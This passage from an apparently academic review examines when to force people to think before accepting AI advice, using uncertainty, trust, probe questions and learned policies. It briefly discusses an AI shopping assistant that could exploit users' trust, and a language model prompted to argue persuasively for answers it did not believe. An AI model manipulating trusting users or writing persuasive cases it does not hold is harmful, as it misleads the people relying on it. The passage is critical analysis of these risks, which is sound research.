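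Smaller studies are more favourable. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 18 people two long AI answers to check, with a limit of five checks per answer. In one answer, every sentence had a label of low, medium or high support. For the other, the U-Lens system ranked specific doubtful claims, explained what might be wrong and suggested how to check them. With U-Lens, people finished in 22.3 minutes instead of 28.8 and reported lower mental demand, effort and frustration. They wasted an average of 0.13 of their five checks on claims with no error, compared with 1.75 with the labels. Their judgements were right 72.5% of the time rather than 62.5%, but the difference was not significant with so few participants.

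U-Lens improved the precision of people's checking, but participants knew it might miss problems. One said there was "no way" they would verify a sentence the system had not marked. Another looked for problems outside the marked text, which used up some of the time the system was meant to save.

Two other studies found benefits of different kinds. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing the AI's confidence significantly improved performance without significantly raising trust. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed AI outlines of diseased tissue on scans. With uncertainty information, they took 38.6 seconds per review instead of 45.2, and their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5. Faster review and higher trust are good if the outlines are right, but the ratings don't measure whether the physicians caught more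 of the wrong ones.

These results do not refute uncertainty triggers, because participants could ignore the displays, but they suggest that the uncertainty estimate and the interface need separate tests. A designer could hide the estimate and use it only to decide when to ask for the person's own answer first, although users might still work out that being asked means the AI is unsure.

### Confident errors

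The main objection to an uncertainty trigger is that it never fires when the AI is confidently wrong. Such errors may be the most dangerous, since neither the advice nor the interface gives the person reason to hesitate.

Repeated sampling has this weakness because a language model that has learned a false claim may repeat it in every sample, and perfect agreement then looks like certainty. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring the uncertainty of individual passages, acknowledges that uncertainty scores based on agreement are lowest for these errors. It also warns that readers may assume unhighlighted passages have been checked.

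Classifiers have a similar problem. Their probabilities have to add up to 100% over the options they were trained on, so an image of a disease not among them may still produce a confident answer. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist complains that "the software will never say that it doesn't know".

The rate of confident errors depends heavily on the model and the measure. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, the tenth of outputs with the highest stated confidence was still wrong 10% of the time. When confidence was measured by agreement among ten samples, the most confident tenth was wrong 13% of the time. The paper's own method, which estimates confidence from past experience, lowered this error rate to 2%, but half of all errors still fell outside the least confident fifth of outputs.

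The results are worse for agents that operate a computer by clicking on the screen. *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* (2026) finds that one such model's stated probability of being right barely differed between correct and incorrect clicks. The paper develops a better measure from the probabilities of the screen coordinates. But among the 5% of clicks this measure ranked safest, more than a quarter were wrong on average.

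*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) compares two models that judge whether online posts break the rules. Confidence was much more useful for choosing which decisions to review with one model than with the other. A developer who replaces a model therefore cannot assume that the old trigger will still work. According to Moghaddam and Alipour's review, language models also rarely express doubt unless prompted, and even then they tend to be strongly overconfident.

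A trigger based on confidence scores works only if wrong answers get lower scores than right ones, and better calibration alone would not ensure this. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence score of 80% and is right 80% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but the trigger cannot separate right answers from wrong ones because they all have the same score.

A single threshold can also treat groups of users differently. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) describes an example in which a model understands the same request correctly in English, Swahili and Javanese, but only the English answer clears the threshold. Even when each language had its own threshold, set to allow 5% errors among accepted answers, the share of answers accepted was 17 to 19 percentage points higher in English than the average for the other languages. With targeted forcing, people who use those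 languages would be interrupted more often for the same level of safety.

### Ways to catch confident errors

Recalibration is the most direct reply. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) sets a threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted answers below a target. Using questions with known answers, the developer calculates the error rate among the responses each threshold would accept and adds a margin for chance. The developer then chooses the most permissive threshold that still meets the target. Unlike an ordinary conformal guarantee, this one applies directly to the cases that users would see without a forcing step.

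Developers can also set the trigger by first deciding what share of faulty outputs it must catch. In *Artificial intelligence (AI)-based multi-organ contour quality assurance with uncertainty estimation*, the researchers chose an uncertainty threshold that met a required clinical sensitivity, which left only a small subset of the AI's outlines for people to review.

Such guarantees need a lot of labelled data. Even if a threshold lets through no errors in testing, the developer needs 59 accepted answers to be 95% sure that the true error rate is below 5%. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* could certify thresholds in more than half of its tests only with at least 300 labels per language, and only on two of the interfaces.

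More fundamentally, rescaling the AI's confidence scores does not change their order. If the AI is more confident in a false diagnosis than in 90% of its true ones, recalibration will not change that. To catch the error, the developer has to trigger forcing at higher confidence levels, which will also interrupt users on most of the correct diagnoses.

A second model can add information that the first one lacks. The software would compare the two models' answers and make the user think harder when they disagree. Suppose the original trigger and the second model each miss 30% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 9%. But if both models learned the same false claim from the same sources, the second won't help catch that error.

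In Anthropic's experiment, an automated classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. This is good evidence for automated checking, although Anthropic used the classifier to block commands, not to make people think about them. The results also suggest that people are a weak second check, since the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through.

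Random checks would catch few confident errors but would show how many there are. If the software forced a random 5% of the 700 unforced cases in the earlier worked example, 35 people would answer first, and about three of them would be facing an error. With the effects assumed there, these checks would avert 0.6 bad decisions and cause 1.6, a net increase of one bad decision per 1,000 cases. That may be acceptable as a way to find out that the trigger has stopped working, as it could after an update to the AI. A hospital that learns the true diagnosis later can get the same information without adding bad decisions by auditing a random sample of old cases.

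The remaining reply is to add stakes as a second trigger. In the earlier mole example, a missed cancer was harmful enough to justify forcing whenever the chance of error was above about 2.4%. AI advice that a mole is harmless, given with 95% confidence, would then trigger forcing, even though most uncertainty triggers would not flag it.

If the AI is 99% sure but wrong, this combined rule fails too. Only a trigger that ignores confidence and fires for every mole the AI calls harmless would catch the error. In a skin clinic, that would come close to uniform forcing, and clinicians might soon become less careful at this step, as programmers do with approval prompts. The testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A trigger based only on the AI's uncertainty and the stakes would treat early and late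 prompts the same way.

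## The view that forcing should follow the user's trust and behaviour

Suppose an AI system gives two clinicians the same wrong diagnosis of a rash, with the same confidence. One checks every suggestion against the patient's history and rejects this one. The other, who has followed the AI all morning without a problem, accepts it at a glance. Forcing would only delay the first clinician, but it might help the second notice the mistake. A trigger based only on the AI's uncertainty and the stakes would force both clinicians or neither, so some researchers have built systems that respond to the user's trust and behaviour instead.

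Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, found that doctors accepted 26% of an AI's misdiagnoses when their trust in it was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. Forcing can therefore reduce overreliance more when trust is high, which means a larger value of *a* in the threshold rule.

Suppose people accept wrong advice at those two rates in a task with two options, and forcing halves both rates but raises underreliance by 5 points. Leaving aside the extra effort, forcing is worthwhile for people with high trust when the chance of an AI error exceeds 28%, and for everyone else when it exceeds 56%. The real gap may be smaller, because people who trust the AI also accept more of its right answers, so forcing can turn more of their correct decisions into wrong ones.

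### Trust over a series of decisions

Srinivasan and Thomason had each participant work through 30 problems. For each one, the participant answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and gave a final answer. The software then showed whether the participant and the AI had been right. The participant then rated how much they trusted the AI to help them, from 0 to 10, and the researchers used this rating as the participant's trust at the start of the next problem.

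Laypeople with a university degree answered school science questions with two options and were right 67% of the time on their own. Some worked with a simulated AI that was well calibrated and right 71% of the time, and others with one that was overconfident and right 64% of the time. Doctors chose among four diagnoses based on a description of the patient's symptoms and were right 74% of the time on their own. They worked only with a well-calibrated simulated AI.

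Before trying any remedy, they observed 20 doctors, as well as 30 laypeople with each AI. Overreliance was highest when trust was 9 or 10, and underreliance was highest when trust was below 5. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times. These rates cover only problems where the person's own answer differed from the AI's.

The correlation does not prove that trust causes the errors. Someone who is bad at science questions might both trust the AI more and accept more of its mistakes. But a trigger only has to predict when people will accept wrong advice, so the correlation is still useful.

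High trust can also be justified, and a fixed cutoff of 8 would interrupt a novice who has good reason to follow a highly accurate AI. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may do little harm when the AI is much more accurate than the user, and they suggest that future systems compare the user's trust with the AI's actual reliability.

### Changing the help as trust changes

In the main experiments, the AI adjusted its help to the person's last trust rating. When trust was below 5, it added a supporting explanation of three or four sentences, and the person had to wait 15 seconds before giving a final answer. When trust was above 8, it added a counter-explanation, which repeated the AI's answer but gave one or two reasons why it might be wrong.

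A control group received no such help, and an "always" group received the explanation whenever the AI disagreed with the person's own answer. Each condition had 30 people for each version of the science task and 20 for the diagnosis task. The table shows changes relative to the control group when trust was low or high enough to trigger the help. The ranges cover the three settings. Total inappropriate reliance is the overreliance rate plus the underreliance rate.

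| Help | Error it was meant to reduce | Total inappropriate reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting explanation when trust was below 5 | Underreliance, down 13–31% | Down 9–38% | Up 10–19% |
| Counter-explanation when trust was above 8 | Overreliance, down 10–23% | Down 19–36% | Up 8–20% |

Both kinds of help improved results in all three settings. Supporting explanations helped most with the overconfident AI, perhaps by helping participants tell its good answers from its bad ones. Simply following that AI more often should not have raised their accuracy, because it was slightly less accurate than they were on their own. When the researchers used both kinds of help in the same session, each helped about as much as it did alone.

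The groups that always saw explanations did less well. Constant supporting explanations lowered doctors' accuracy. In the science task with the calibrated AI, they also made people with low trust reject even more right answers. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that these groups saw so many misleading explanations that they stopped believing any. Constant counter-explanations generally had weaker effects than targeted ones. With the overconfident AI, people with high trust did worse with constant counter-explanations than with no help.

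The explanations gave people new information as well as a reason to think. To separate the two, the researchers also tried a plain pause, which is much closer to the wait design of Buçinca and colleagues. They tested it only on science questions with the calibrated AI. When trust was above 8, the person saw the AI's answer and a request to consider it carefully, then had to wait 10 seconds before deciding. The pause reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy.

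When trust was below 5, delaying the AI's answer by 10 seconds, with a message that it was thinking, made little difference. This is unsurprising, since a delay gives a distrustful person no new reason to accept good advice. Forcing seems suited to reducing overreliance, but people who rely on the AI too little need better evidence that it is right.

### The test with a real language model

Srinivasan and Thomason repeated the science task with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. For each question, the software sampled ten lines of reasoning from the model and used the most common answer. One of these lines then served as the explanation. With 30 people in each condition, the results were:

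| Measure | No help | Help based on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance when trust was above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Underreliance when trust was below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Accuracy at either extreme | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The 14-point drop in overreliance is close to the 16-point drop that forcing produced in the nutrition experiment. But people with high trust still accepted more than two in five of the wrong answers they had initially disagreed with.

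The way the software chose counter-explanations may partly explain this. It needed a line of reasoning that led to the other answer, so it had none to show when all ten samples agreed. In effect, it showed a counter-explanation only when the user's trust was high and the model was somewhat uncertain. That is sensible under the threshold rule, but it leaves people unprotected when they trust a model that is consistently wrong.

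### What the trust experiments show about targeting

Every participant in these experiments first answered every problem themselves, and the software locked the answer buttons for 10 seconds to make them read the question. The experiments therefore tested targeted help on top of a forcing step that applied to every problem. The results suggest that people who have already answered for themselves can still benefit from a second intervention at certain moments. They do not show that an intervention triggered by trust could replace the first answer or save time.

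The first answer also gave the software a useful signal. If people's mistakes on the two-option science questions were unrelated to the calibrated AI's, people and the AI would have disagreed on about 43% of questions. The AI would have been wrong on 45% of those, compared with 29% of all questions. Disagreement would therefore have been a fairly good trigger, catching two-thirds of the AI's errors, but the software can detect it only by asking people for their own answer every time.

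The comparison with the "always" groups is more relevant to targeting, but the researchers tested significance only against the group with no help. They can say with some confidence that targeted explanations did better than no help. Targeted explanations also did better on average than constant ones, but with groups of 20 or 30, that difference could be due to chance.

For the plain pause, even that pattern is missing, because no group had to pause on every problem. Pausing on every problem, or the same number of times at random, might have worked just as well. The most direct test of forcing triggered by trust therefore provides no evidence about the trigger itself.

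The figures for moments of high and low trust have further weaknesses. The help can change how much people trust the AI, so those who rated their trust at 9 in one group may have differed from those who did so in another. The samples were also small. When the researchers averaged each person's results separately, most groups had fewer than ten people with enough problems to calculate overreliance or underreliance at the extremes of trust.

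### Estimating trust without asking

Outside an experiment, users may not want to rate their trust after every decision. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tried to infer the ratings from the history of each session. One estimate was the AI's accuracy on the last five problems, and another was how much more accurate the AI had been than the user. They also tried running scores that rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong, and they trained a simple regression model. They developed the estimates on data from 45 sessions and tested them on another 30.

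They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision and recall here describe how well the software detects moments of high or low trust, not how well it detects wrong AI outputs. The score is 1 if both are perfect and falls sharply if either is low.

The estimates' F1 scores ranged from 0.345 to 0.495 for high trust and from 0.42 to 0.50 for low trust. If precision and recall are equal, an F1 of 0.5 means that half of the flagged moments are false alarms and the software misses half of the real ones. If a third of all moments involved high trust, software that flagged every moment would also score 0.5. A forcing trigger based on these estimates would therefore work poorly.

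They would also be hard to use in practice, because they all depend on knowing whether the AI's earlier answers were right. The participants and the software got this information after every problem, but a clinic may not have it for weeks, if ever.

Asking users directly about their trust may be less of a burden than it seems. In one check, final accuracy was 61.9% among people who rated their trust after each problem and 60.2% among those who did not. Overreliance was also similar, at 34.8% and 37.2%, so there was no sign that the question changed how people used the advice. But if users learn that a trust rating of 9 brings a delay, they may start to report an 8 to avoid it.

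### Testing users with planted errors

Observing how people respond to wrong advice avoids this problem. In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) used probe questions, in which the software deliberately gives a wrong suggestion on a question with a known answer. A person who accepts the suggestion is probably accepting other errors too.

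Participants played doctors who had 20 minutes to treat as many alien patients as possible. Each alien was a logic puzzle in which rules linked symptoms to medicines. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a less effective one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Depending on the question, people saw the AI's advice immediately, saw it after they had decided, or got no advice.

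In the first experiment, with 147 people, the researchers called the half who accepted the most faulty suggestions "overreliers". Two probe questions were enough to predict which half a person was in with 92% accuracy. Easy probes worked better than hard ones, presumably because almost anyone may follow bad advice on a hard puzzle. Response times and personality scores, including Need for Cognition, did not improve the prediction.

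The 92% figure may be somewhat inflated, because the overreliance rate that defined the two halves appears to have included answers to the probes themselves. It is still much better than the results of attempts to infer trust from a session's history.

The researchers used data from an earlier study to choose the help that had worked best for each group:

| AI's uncertainty | Question | Overreliers | Other participants |
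|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Easy | Advice at once | Decide first |
| Low | Hard | Advice at once | Advice at once |
| High | Easy or hard | No advice | Advice at once |

The policy therefore hid uncertain advice from overreliers instead of forcing them to think before accepting it. The other participants still saw the advice, because they could check a wrong suggestion quickly and use what they learned to find a better answer.

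A second experiment, with 526 people, compared this policy with three others. The swapped policy gave each group the help designed for the other, the plain policy always showed advice at once, and the random policy chose among the three kinds of help for each question. Everyone received random help until they had answered two probes, which took about six minutes. The scores in the table are percentage points above or below the AI's own score, and the times are averages per question:

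| Policy | Overreliers' score | Others' score | Overreliers' time | Others' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | +3 | +5 | 32.5 s | 50.6 s |
| Swapped | −3 | +8 | 37.5 s | 39.8 s |
| Plain advice | −3 | +9 | 31.0 s | 43.5 s |
| Random | −10 | +9 | 39.1 s | 48.6 s |

Overreliers did significantly better with the personalised policy than with any alternative, and it was the only policy under which they outscored the AI. The other participants' scores did not differ significantly between policies. Across all participants, personalising did not significantly improve accuracy.

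The experiment is good evidence that the same wrong output is more dangerous for some people than for others. Hiding uncertain advice improved overreliers' scores by 6 points compared with plain advice. Under the swapped policy, the other participants had the same protection, but their scores did not improve.

However, the researchers unrealistically treated the AI as uncertain exactly when its suggestion was wrong, so the policy hid every wrong suggestion from overreliers and none of the right ones. With a real uncertainty estimate, the policy would miss some wrong suggestions and hide some right ones. The size of the benefit is therefore a poor guide to what a hospital could expect.

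The results for the other participants include a small test of targeted forcing. Their personalised policy was the same as plain advice, except that they had to decide first on easy questions when the AI was certain, which was about 40% of questions. They took 7 seconds longer per question on average and were no more accurate. Forcing careful people to think about easy questions seems to waste their time when the AI is not badly wrong on those questions.

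### How early help shapes later habits

Swaroop and colleagues were surprised that the personalised policy slowed the careful participants down, because it had not done so in their first experiment. The main difference was that everyone received a random mixture of help for 10 minutes before the policy changed in the first experiment, and for about six minutes in the second.

In the first experiment, these participants accepted wrong suggestions 22% of the time in the second half of the session, whatever the policy. In the second experiment, the rate was 18% for those who continued with random help but 41% for those who moved to the personalised policy. The researchers think the longer period of mixed help taught people to verify the AI's suggestions. Those who changed policy early developed a wider range of habits. Some followed the AI uncritically and others ignored it, and those who ignored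 it were much slower than everyone else.

Swaroop and colleagues ran this analysis only after seeing the unexpected result, so it needs a separate test. If it holds up, a trigger cannot treat each decision separately, because the help people receive now affects how they use advice later. Under this policy, people decided first only when the AI was not badly wrong, so deciding first gave them no practice at catching its worst errors. A designer might do better to vary the help at first, including some forced decisions, before targeting it.

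Careful participants also adapted to the swapped policy, which hid advice whenever the AI was uncertain. They followed the remaining advice more readily, worked faster and rated the AI as more helpful than people did under any other policy. Following the advice more readily was reasonable because the software had already hidden every wrong suggestion. If the trigger missed some errors, the same habit would make people more likely to accept them.

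An early estimate of someone's overreliance may therefore become outdated because of the policy it triggers. The careful participants in the second experiment had passed the probes after about six minutes, but they later accepted 41% of wrong suggestions under the personalised policy. Such a system would have to repeat its probes throughout the session.

### Unlocking the AI once the user has started to think

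Software can also look for direct evidence that the person has thought about the task. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, built a writing assistant called Engage-to-Unlock, which at first gives guidance but will not write text for the user. It offers direct help with writing once the user's draft contains a position and at least one argument for it. A language model checks whether the draft meets this condition, and a progress indicator shows the user how close they are.

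This approach forces everyone at the start but adjusts how long the forcing lasts. A person who already knows what they want to argue can unlock the assistant quickly, whereas a fixed wait would delay them needlessly. The condition for unlocking is also harder to cheat than the 20-word minimum in Chen and Gero's experiment.

Su and colleagues tested the idea with 398 people, who wrote an essay about the four-day working week using four short source summaries. Some had no AI, some had an ordinary chatbot, and some had Engage-to-Unlock. A fourth group had the same assistant as the Engage-to-Unlock group, but it unlocked for each person at the time recorded for someone in that group, regardless of what the new person had written. Comparing the last two groups should show whether responding to people's own engagement helps or whether a delay is enough.

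After writing, everyone worked without AI help to judge eight AI-generated passages about the same sources. Half of the passages misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it did not support.

| Average result | Ordinary chatbot | Matched delay | Engage-to-Unlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing time | 23.3 min | 27.6 min | 28.0 min |
| Time judging passages | 22.2 min | 20.3 min | 17.4 min |
| Prompts sent to the AI | 3.4 | 5.4 | 7.7 |
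| Share of essay matching AI text | 47% | 25% | 27% |
| Flaws found and correctly classified | 38% | 45% | 44% |

People spent almost five minutes longer on the essay with Engage-to-Unlock than with the ordinary chatbot, but they then judged the passages almost five minutes faster. They reported more effort, though not significantly more frustration or disruption. This result is more favourable than in Chen and Gero's experiment, where every form of friction raised frustration.

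The benefit over a simple delay is less clear. People in the Engage-to-Unlock group sent more prompts and judged the passages about three minutes faster than those in the matched-delay group. But the two groups took about the same time to write, copied similar amounts of AI text and found similar numbers of flaws. Overall accuracy in judging passages ranged from 62% to 66% and did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

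The researchers recruited the matched-delay group later, so they did not assign people at random between it and the other groups. In the matched-delay group, 34 of the 94 people never unlocked direct writing help, including 14 affected by a timer fault, compared with 9 of the 107 people in the Engage-to-Unlock group. The faster judgements might therefore partly reflect different participants or different access to the AI.

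The experiment does show that elapsed time is a poor measure of thought. Of the 60 people in the matched-delay group who unlocked the assistant, only 22 had written a position and a supporting argument by then, and 16 had written nothing. A designer who wants people to form a view before they see the AI's answer would do better to check that they have formed one than to set a timer.

A similar system in a clinic might show the AI's diagnosis once the clinician had entered a provisional diagnosis and one finding that supports it. This could shorten each forced decision for clinicians who have already thought about the case, but it would not identify which patients need the step. Su and colleagues also tested writing, not whether people accept wrong advice.

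### Is it manipulation to model the user?

A system that detects when people are most trusting could be used to exploit them as well as protect them. For instance, a shopping assistant might recommend its owner's most profitable products when users trust it most. Even a well-meant system might steer people towards a decision without telling them why its behaviour had changed.

Srinivasan and Thomason reply that their aim is to recognise when trust interferes with a person's reasoning, not to make the person behave in a certain way. They condemn using models of users' trust to misrepresent the AI's beliefs or cause distress, and they urge designers to tell users that the AI is modelling their trust.

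Disclosure answers part of the objection, since people could then refuse to use the system or discount the doubts it suddenly raises. But the explanations can still mislead them. In the main experiments, the researchers told the language model that wrote the supporting explanations to argue convincingly for an answer even if it did not believe the answer was correct. People with low trust therefore sometimes saw a persuasive case for a wrong diagnosis. A clinician who knew only that the software was tracking their trust would not know this.

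The test with the real language model avoided some of this problem because the explanations came from reasoning the model had already produced when answering the question. A plain pause avoids the problem completely because it adds no argument for or against the advice. If manipulation is the main worry, forcing is a safer response to high trust than an explanation written to persuade.

Probe questions raise a different difficulty because they work by misleading people. This is harmless in a game about aliens, but a hospital could not show staff a false diagnosis for a real patient to test whether they accept it. It could instead use old cases with known outcomes and reveal the truth immediately afterwards. Swaroop and colleagues point out that airport baggage screening already uses similar trials to keep staff alert. A hospital could tell staff that some cases are tests without saying which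 ones, but this might make them more careful than usual and hide the overreliance the probes are meant to find.

Users also have reason to ask whose interests the model serves. Srinivasan and Thomason note that a company selling an AI assistant to clinicians may worry more about overreliance than underreliance, because it could be liable when a clinician follows bad advice. They suggest weighting each kind of mistake separately and using the combined score to train a policy for when to intervene. A company could then choose weights that reduce its liability but lead doctors to reject more good advice, which could harm patients. Telling users that the system models their trust would not reveal that choice.

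## The view that a policy should be learned from data

A designer who writes a trigger by hand has to guess how people will respond to each kind of help, and often guesses wrong. For example, explanations generally don't help people reject an AI's mistakes, though many researchers expected them to. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) argue that the field does not yet know which kind of help suits which situation, and propose learning the rule from records of real decisions.

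Such a rule, called an assistance policy, maps the current situation to a type of AI assistance. Their study had 64 possible situations and four types of assistance, which allows 4⁶⁴, or about 3 × 10³⁸, different policies. Experiments could compare only a few of these. But if the software records which type of assistance people received in each situation and whether they then decided correctly, it can estimate the best type for each situation separately.

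Learning from data also avoids the threshold rule's need for separate estimates of the chance of an AI error and of the good and harm that forcing does. Suppose a hospital randomly chooses, for each case, whether clinicians see the AI's diagnosis immediately or have to enter their own first. If clinicians who assess rashes late in a shift are right 70% of the time when they answer first and 62% when they see the AI's diagnosis first, forcing improves accuracy in that situation. The hospital does not need to know whether the AI was unsure or the clinicians were tired. No clinician sees the same case both ways, but random assignment makes the two sets of cases comparable.

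### How the software learns

In reinforcement learning, software learns from experience which actions bring the highest total reward. Here the actions are types of help, and the reward depends on how well the person decides. Buçinca and colleagues used an offline version, which learns from previously collected data. An online version learns while people use it and may try harmful actions on them.

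Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as an obese cook who wanted to lose weight and become more flexible. The better set had a clear advantage on one of four factors: exercise intensity, the person's goal, a medical condition or safety. Five variables described the state, which is the situation at each question:

| Variable | Possible values |
|---|---|
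| Participant's Need for Cognition | Low or high |
| Factor that decides the question | Intensity, goal, condition or safety |
| AI's "uncertainty" | AI right or AI wrong |
| Participant's accuracy so far on that factor | Low or high, divided at 60% |
| Participant's score on three opening questions | Low or high, divided at 50% |

One variable has four values and the others have two, so there are 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 64, states. In each state, the software could take one of four actions:

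- It could give no advice.
- It could show an explanation alone, such as the fact that pilates supports flexibility, and leave the person to draw the conclusion.
- It could show a recommendation with an explanation.
- It could offer the recommendation and explanation on demand, hidden until the person clicked.

The reward combined two aims:

r = (1 − λ)p + λd

In this formula, p is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly and 0 if not. (In the threshold rule, p stood for the chance of an AI error.) The value of d is 1 if the person later answers a test question on the same factor correctly without help. The designer sets λ between 0 and 1 to decide how much learning matters compared with immediate accuracy.

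The software keeps a table with a value, Q, for every action in every state. After each recorded decision, the algorithm, called Q-learning, updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here s is the state, a is the action, and s′ is the state at the next question. max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action available in s′. The learning rate α controls how far one decision moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ controls how much future rewards count. Once the values settle, the policy is to take the action with the highest Q in each state.

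For the accuracy policy, the researchers set both λ and γ to 0. Suppose that in some state a recommendation with an explanation has a value of 0.52 and no advice has a value of 0.50. A participant in that state sees the recommendation and answers wrongly, so r is 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the recommendation's new value is 0.52 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.52), or 0.468. No advice now has the higher value, so the policy for that state changes.

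With γ at 0, the next state drops out of the formula. Each Q becomes a kind of running average of how often people in that state answered correctly with that help. The accuracy policy therefore chooses help one step at a time, without considering how that help might change people's later habits.

For the learning policy, λ was 1 and γ was 0.99. If the current value is 9.5, the best action at the next question is worth 9.0, and the participant later passes the unaided test (r = 1), the new value is 9.5 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.99 × 9.0 − 9.5), or about 9.54. Values are higher here because each one includes rewards from many later questions.

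### How much data the policy had

The training data came from 142 people recruited online. Each answered 24 questions with some form of help and nine test questions without it. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the 24 questions. For each block of 12 questions, the software assigned one type of help to each factor, largely at random, so that the researchers could measure what people learned from that help.

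This produced 3,408 decisions for a table with 256 entries, an average of about 13 per entry. In the states where the AI was wrong, the average was below seven. The researchers also chose to use the no-advice option less often than the other kinds of help, so they had the least data on an action that later turned out to be important.

Thirteen decisions are too few to show reliably which kind of help is better in a single state. For the usual 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 50% to 60%, researchers would need nearly 400 decisions for each kind of help. A policy can still do well overall if a few large differences hold across many states, but some of its finer distinctions are probably noise.

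### Results of the two experiments

Buçinca and colleagues then tested the policies on new participants. In the first experiment, one group received help chosen by the accuracy policy, another received help chosen by the learning policy, and a third received advice with an explanation on every question. The second experiment added a group under a policy trained on both aims equally, a group that saw only explanations, and a group that received one of the four kinds of help at random on each question. People under the learned policies got the version trained for their level of Need for Cognition.

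| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 316 | 964 |
| AI's own accuracy | 71.4% | 73.3% |
| Accuracy policy compared with explained advice every time | Better in both groups | Better in both groups |
| Accuracy policy compared with explanations alone | Not tested | Better in both groups |
| Accuracy policy compared with random help | Not tested | Better in both groups |
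| Where the team significantly outperformed the AI | High Need for Cognition, 75% | Low Need for Cognition, 77% |

All the improvements in the table are statistically significant, so the result for immediate accuracy is fairly solid. It also appeared twice with new participants. Complementarity is less consistent, since it appeared in one group in the first experiment and in the other group in the second.

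The learning policy was much less successful. In the first experiment, people low in Need for Cognition learned more with it than with the accuracy policy, but neither group learned significantly more than people who always saw explained advice. In the second experiment, the policy did not significantly affect learning overall. The researchers suspect that participants had too little practice, because they got only 15 questions with help instead of 21. The explanations also stated facts about exercise without teaching people how to weigh a goal against a medical condition.

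The policy trained on both aims did about as well as the accuracy policy on immediate decisions. It also had γ set to 0, meaning it did not plan ahead. Only the policy trained for learning planned ahead, and it had the weakest results. That does not prove that planning is useless, because learning was also harder to measure than accuracy.

Participants' ratings show no sign that adaptive help is unpopular. In the first experiment, people high in Need for Cognition trusted the accuracy policy more than constant explained advice, and people low in it trusted the learning policy more. In the second, the only significant difference in ratings was that people high in Need for Cognition felt they had learned more with the accuracy policy and the combined policy than with explained advice, random help or the learning policy. Their test scores showed no such difference, so these ratings were a poor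 measure of what they had learned.

One result also complicates the theory behind cognitive forcing. In the second experiment, people low in Need for Cognition who saw only explanations learned more than those who saw advice with explanations, but they also relied more on the AI when it was wrong. Both differences were only just significant. In the first experiment, overreliance and learning were almost uncorrelated. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that some people think about a misleading explanation and find it convincing. If so, making people think harder will not always prevent overreliance.

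### What the accuracy policy had learned

The accuracy policy worked mostly by withholding wrong advice. When the AI was right, the policy usually showed a recommendation with an explanation or an explanation alone. When the AI was wrong, the best action for people high in Need for Cognition was usually to give no advice. For people low in Need for Cognition, the policy sometimes gave no advice and sometimes offered it on demand.

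It could do this only because the "uncertainty" variable recorded whether the AI was wrong. The researchers call this unrealistic but say it reduced confounding factors in the experiment. No deployed system has this information. A system that did would not need a person, because the task had two options and ruling out a wrong recommendation would leave the right answer.

The AI was 71.4% accurate in the first experiment, but the policy that controlled its advice had enough information to answer every question correctly. This weakens the evidence for complementarity, because people outperformed the AI with this policy's help and might not do so with a real uncertainty estimate.

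A rough calculation shows the size of the difference. People high in Need for Cognition were right 59% of the time on their own. If they did equally well when the policy withheld wrong advice, they must have been right on about 81% of the other questions to average 75%. If the software instead had only the trigger from the earlier worked example, it would withhold 70% of wrong outputs and 20% of right ones. Assuming people were right 35% of the time when they saw wrong advice, their overall accuracy would drop to about 70%, slightly below the AI's own, and complementarity would disappear.

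The main rule the software learned was to show the advice when the AI is right and hide it when the AI is wrong, which a designer could have written without any data. Swaroop and colleagues' policy for overreliers in the alien game already did much the same, also using perfect knowledge of when the AI was wrong.

Personality seems to have added little to the accuracy policy. To test this, the researchers randomly reassigned participants to the low and high groups 1,000 times and trained new policies each time. The real groups' accuracy policies did not differ significantly more than those of the random groups, but their learning policies did.

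The policy used on-demand advice for people low in Need for Cognition when the AI was wrong. To understand why, the researchers checked how often people in the training data had clicked to see the advice. Unexpectedly, people low in Need for Cognition had opened it only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others, so for most of them advice on demand was nearly the same as no advice.

The 2021 nutrition study treated the on-demand design as a light form of forcing, but the click rates suggest that it may reduce overreliance in some people simply because they never see the advice, good or bad. If people low in Need for Cognition clicked equally often whether the AI was right or wrong, they would miss about four-fifths of its correct recommendations under a uniform on-demand design.

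### What this means for targeted forcing

No group in either experiment had a forcing step on every question. The software could not make people decide first, and on-demand advice was only one of its four options. The experiments therefore cannot show whether a learned policy keeps the accuracy gains of uniform forcing. They show only that it improves on always giving advice with an explanation, always giving an explanation alone, and giving help at random.

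Comparing the random group with the accuracy-policy group does not quite isolate the effect of timing, either, because the two groups received the four kinds of help in different proportions.

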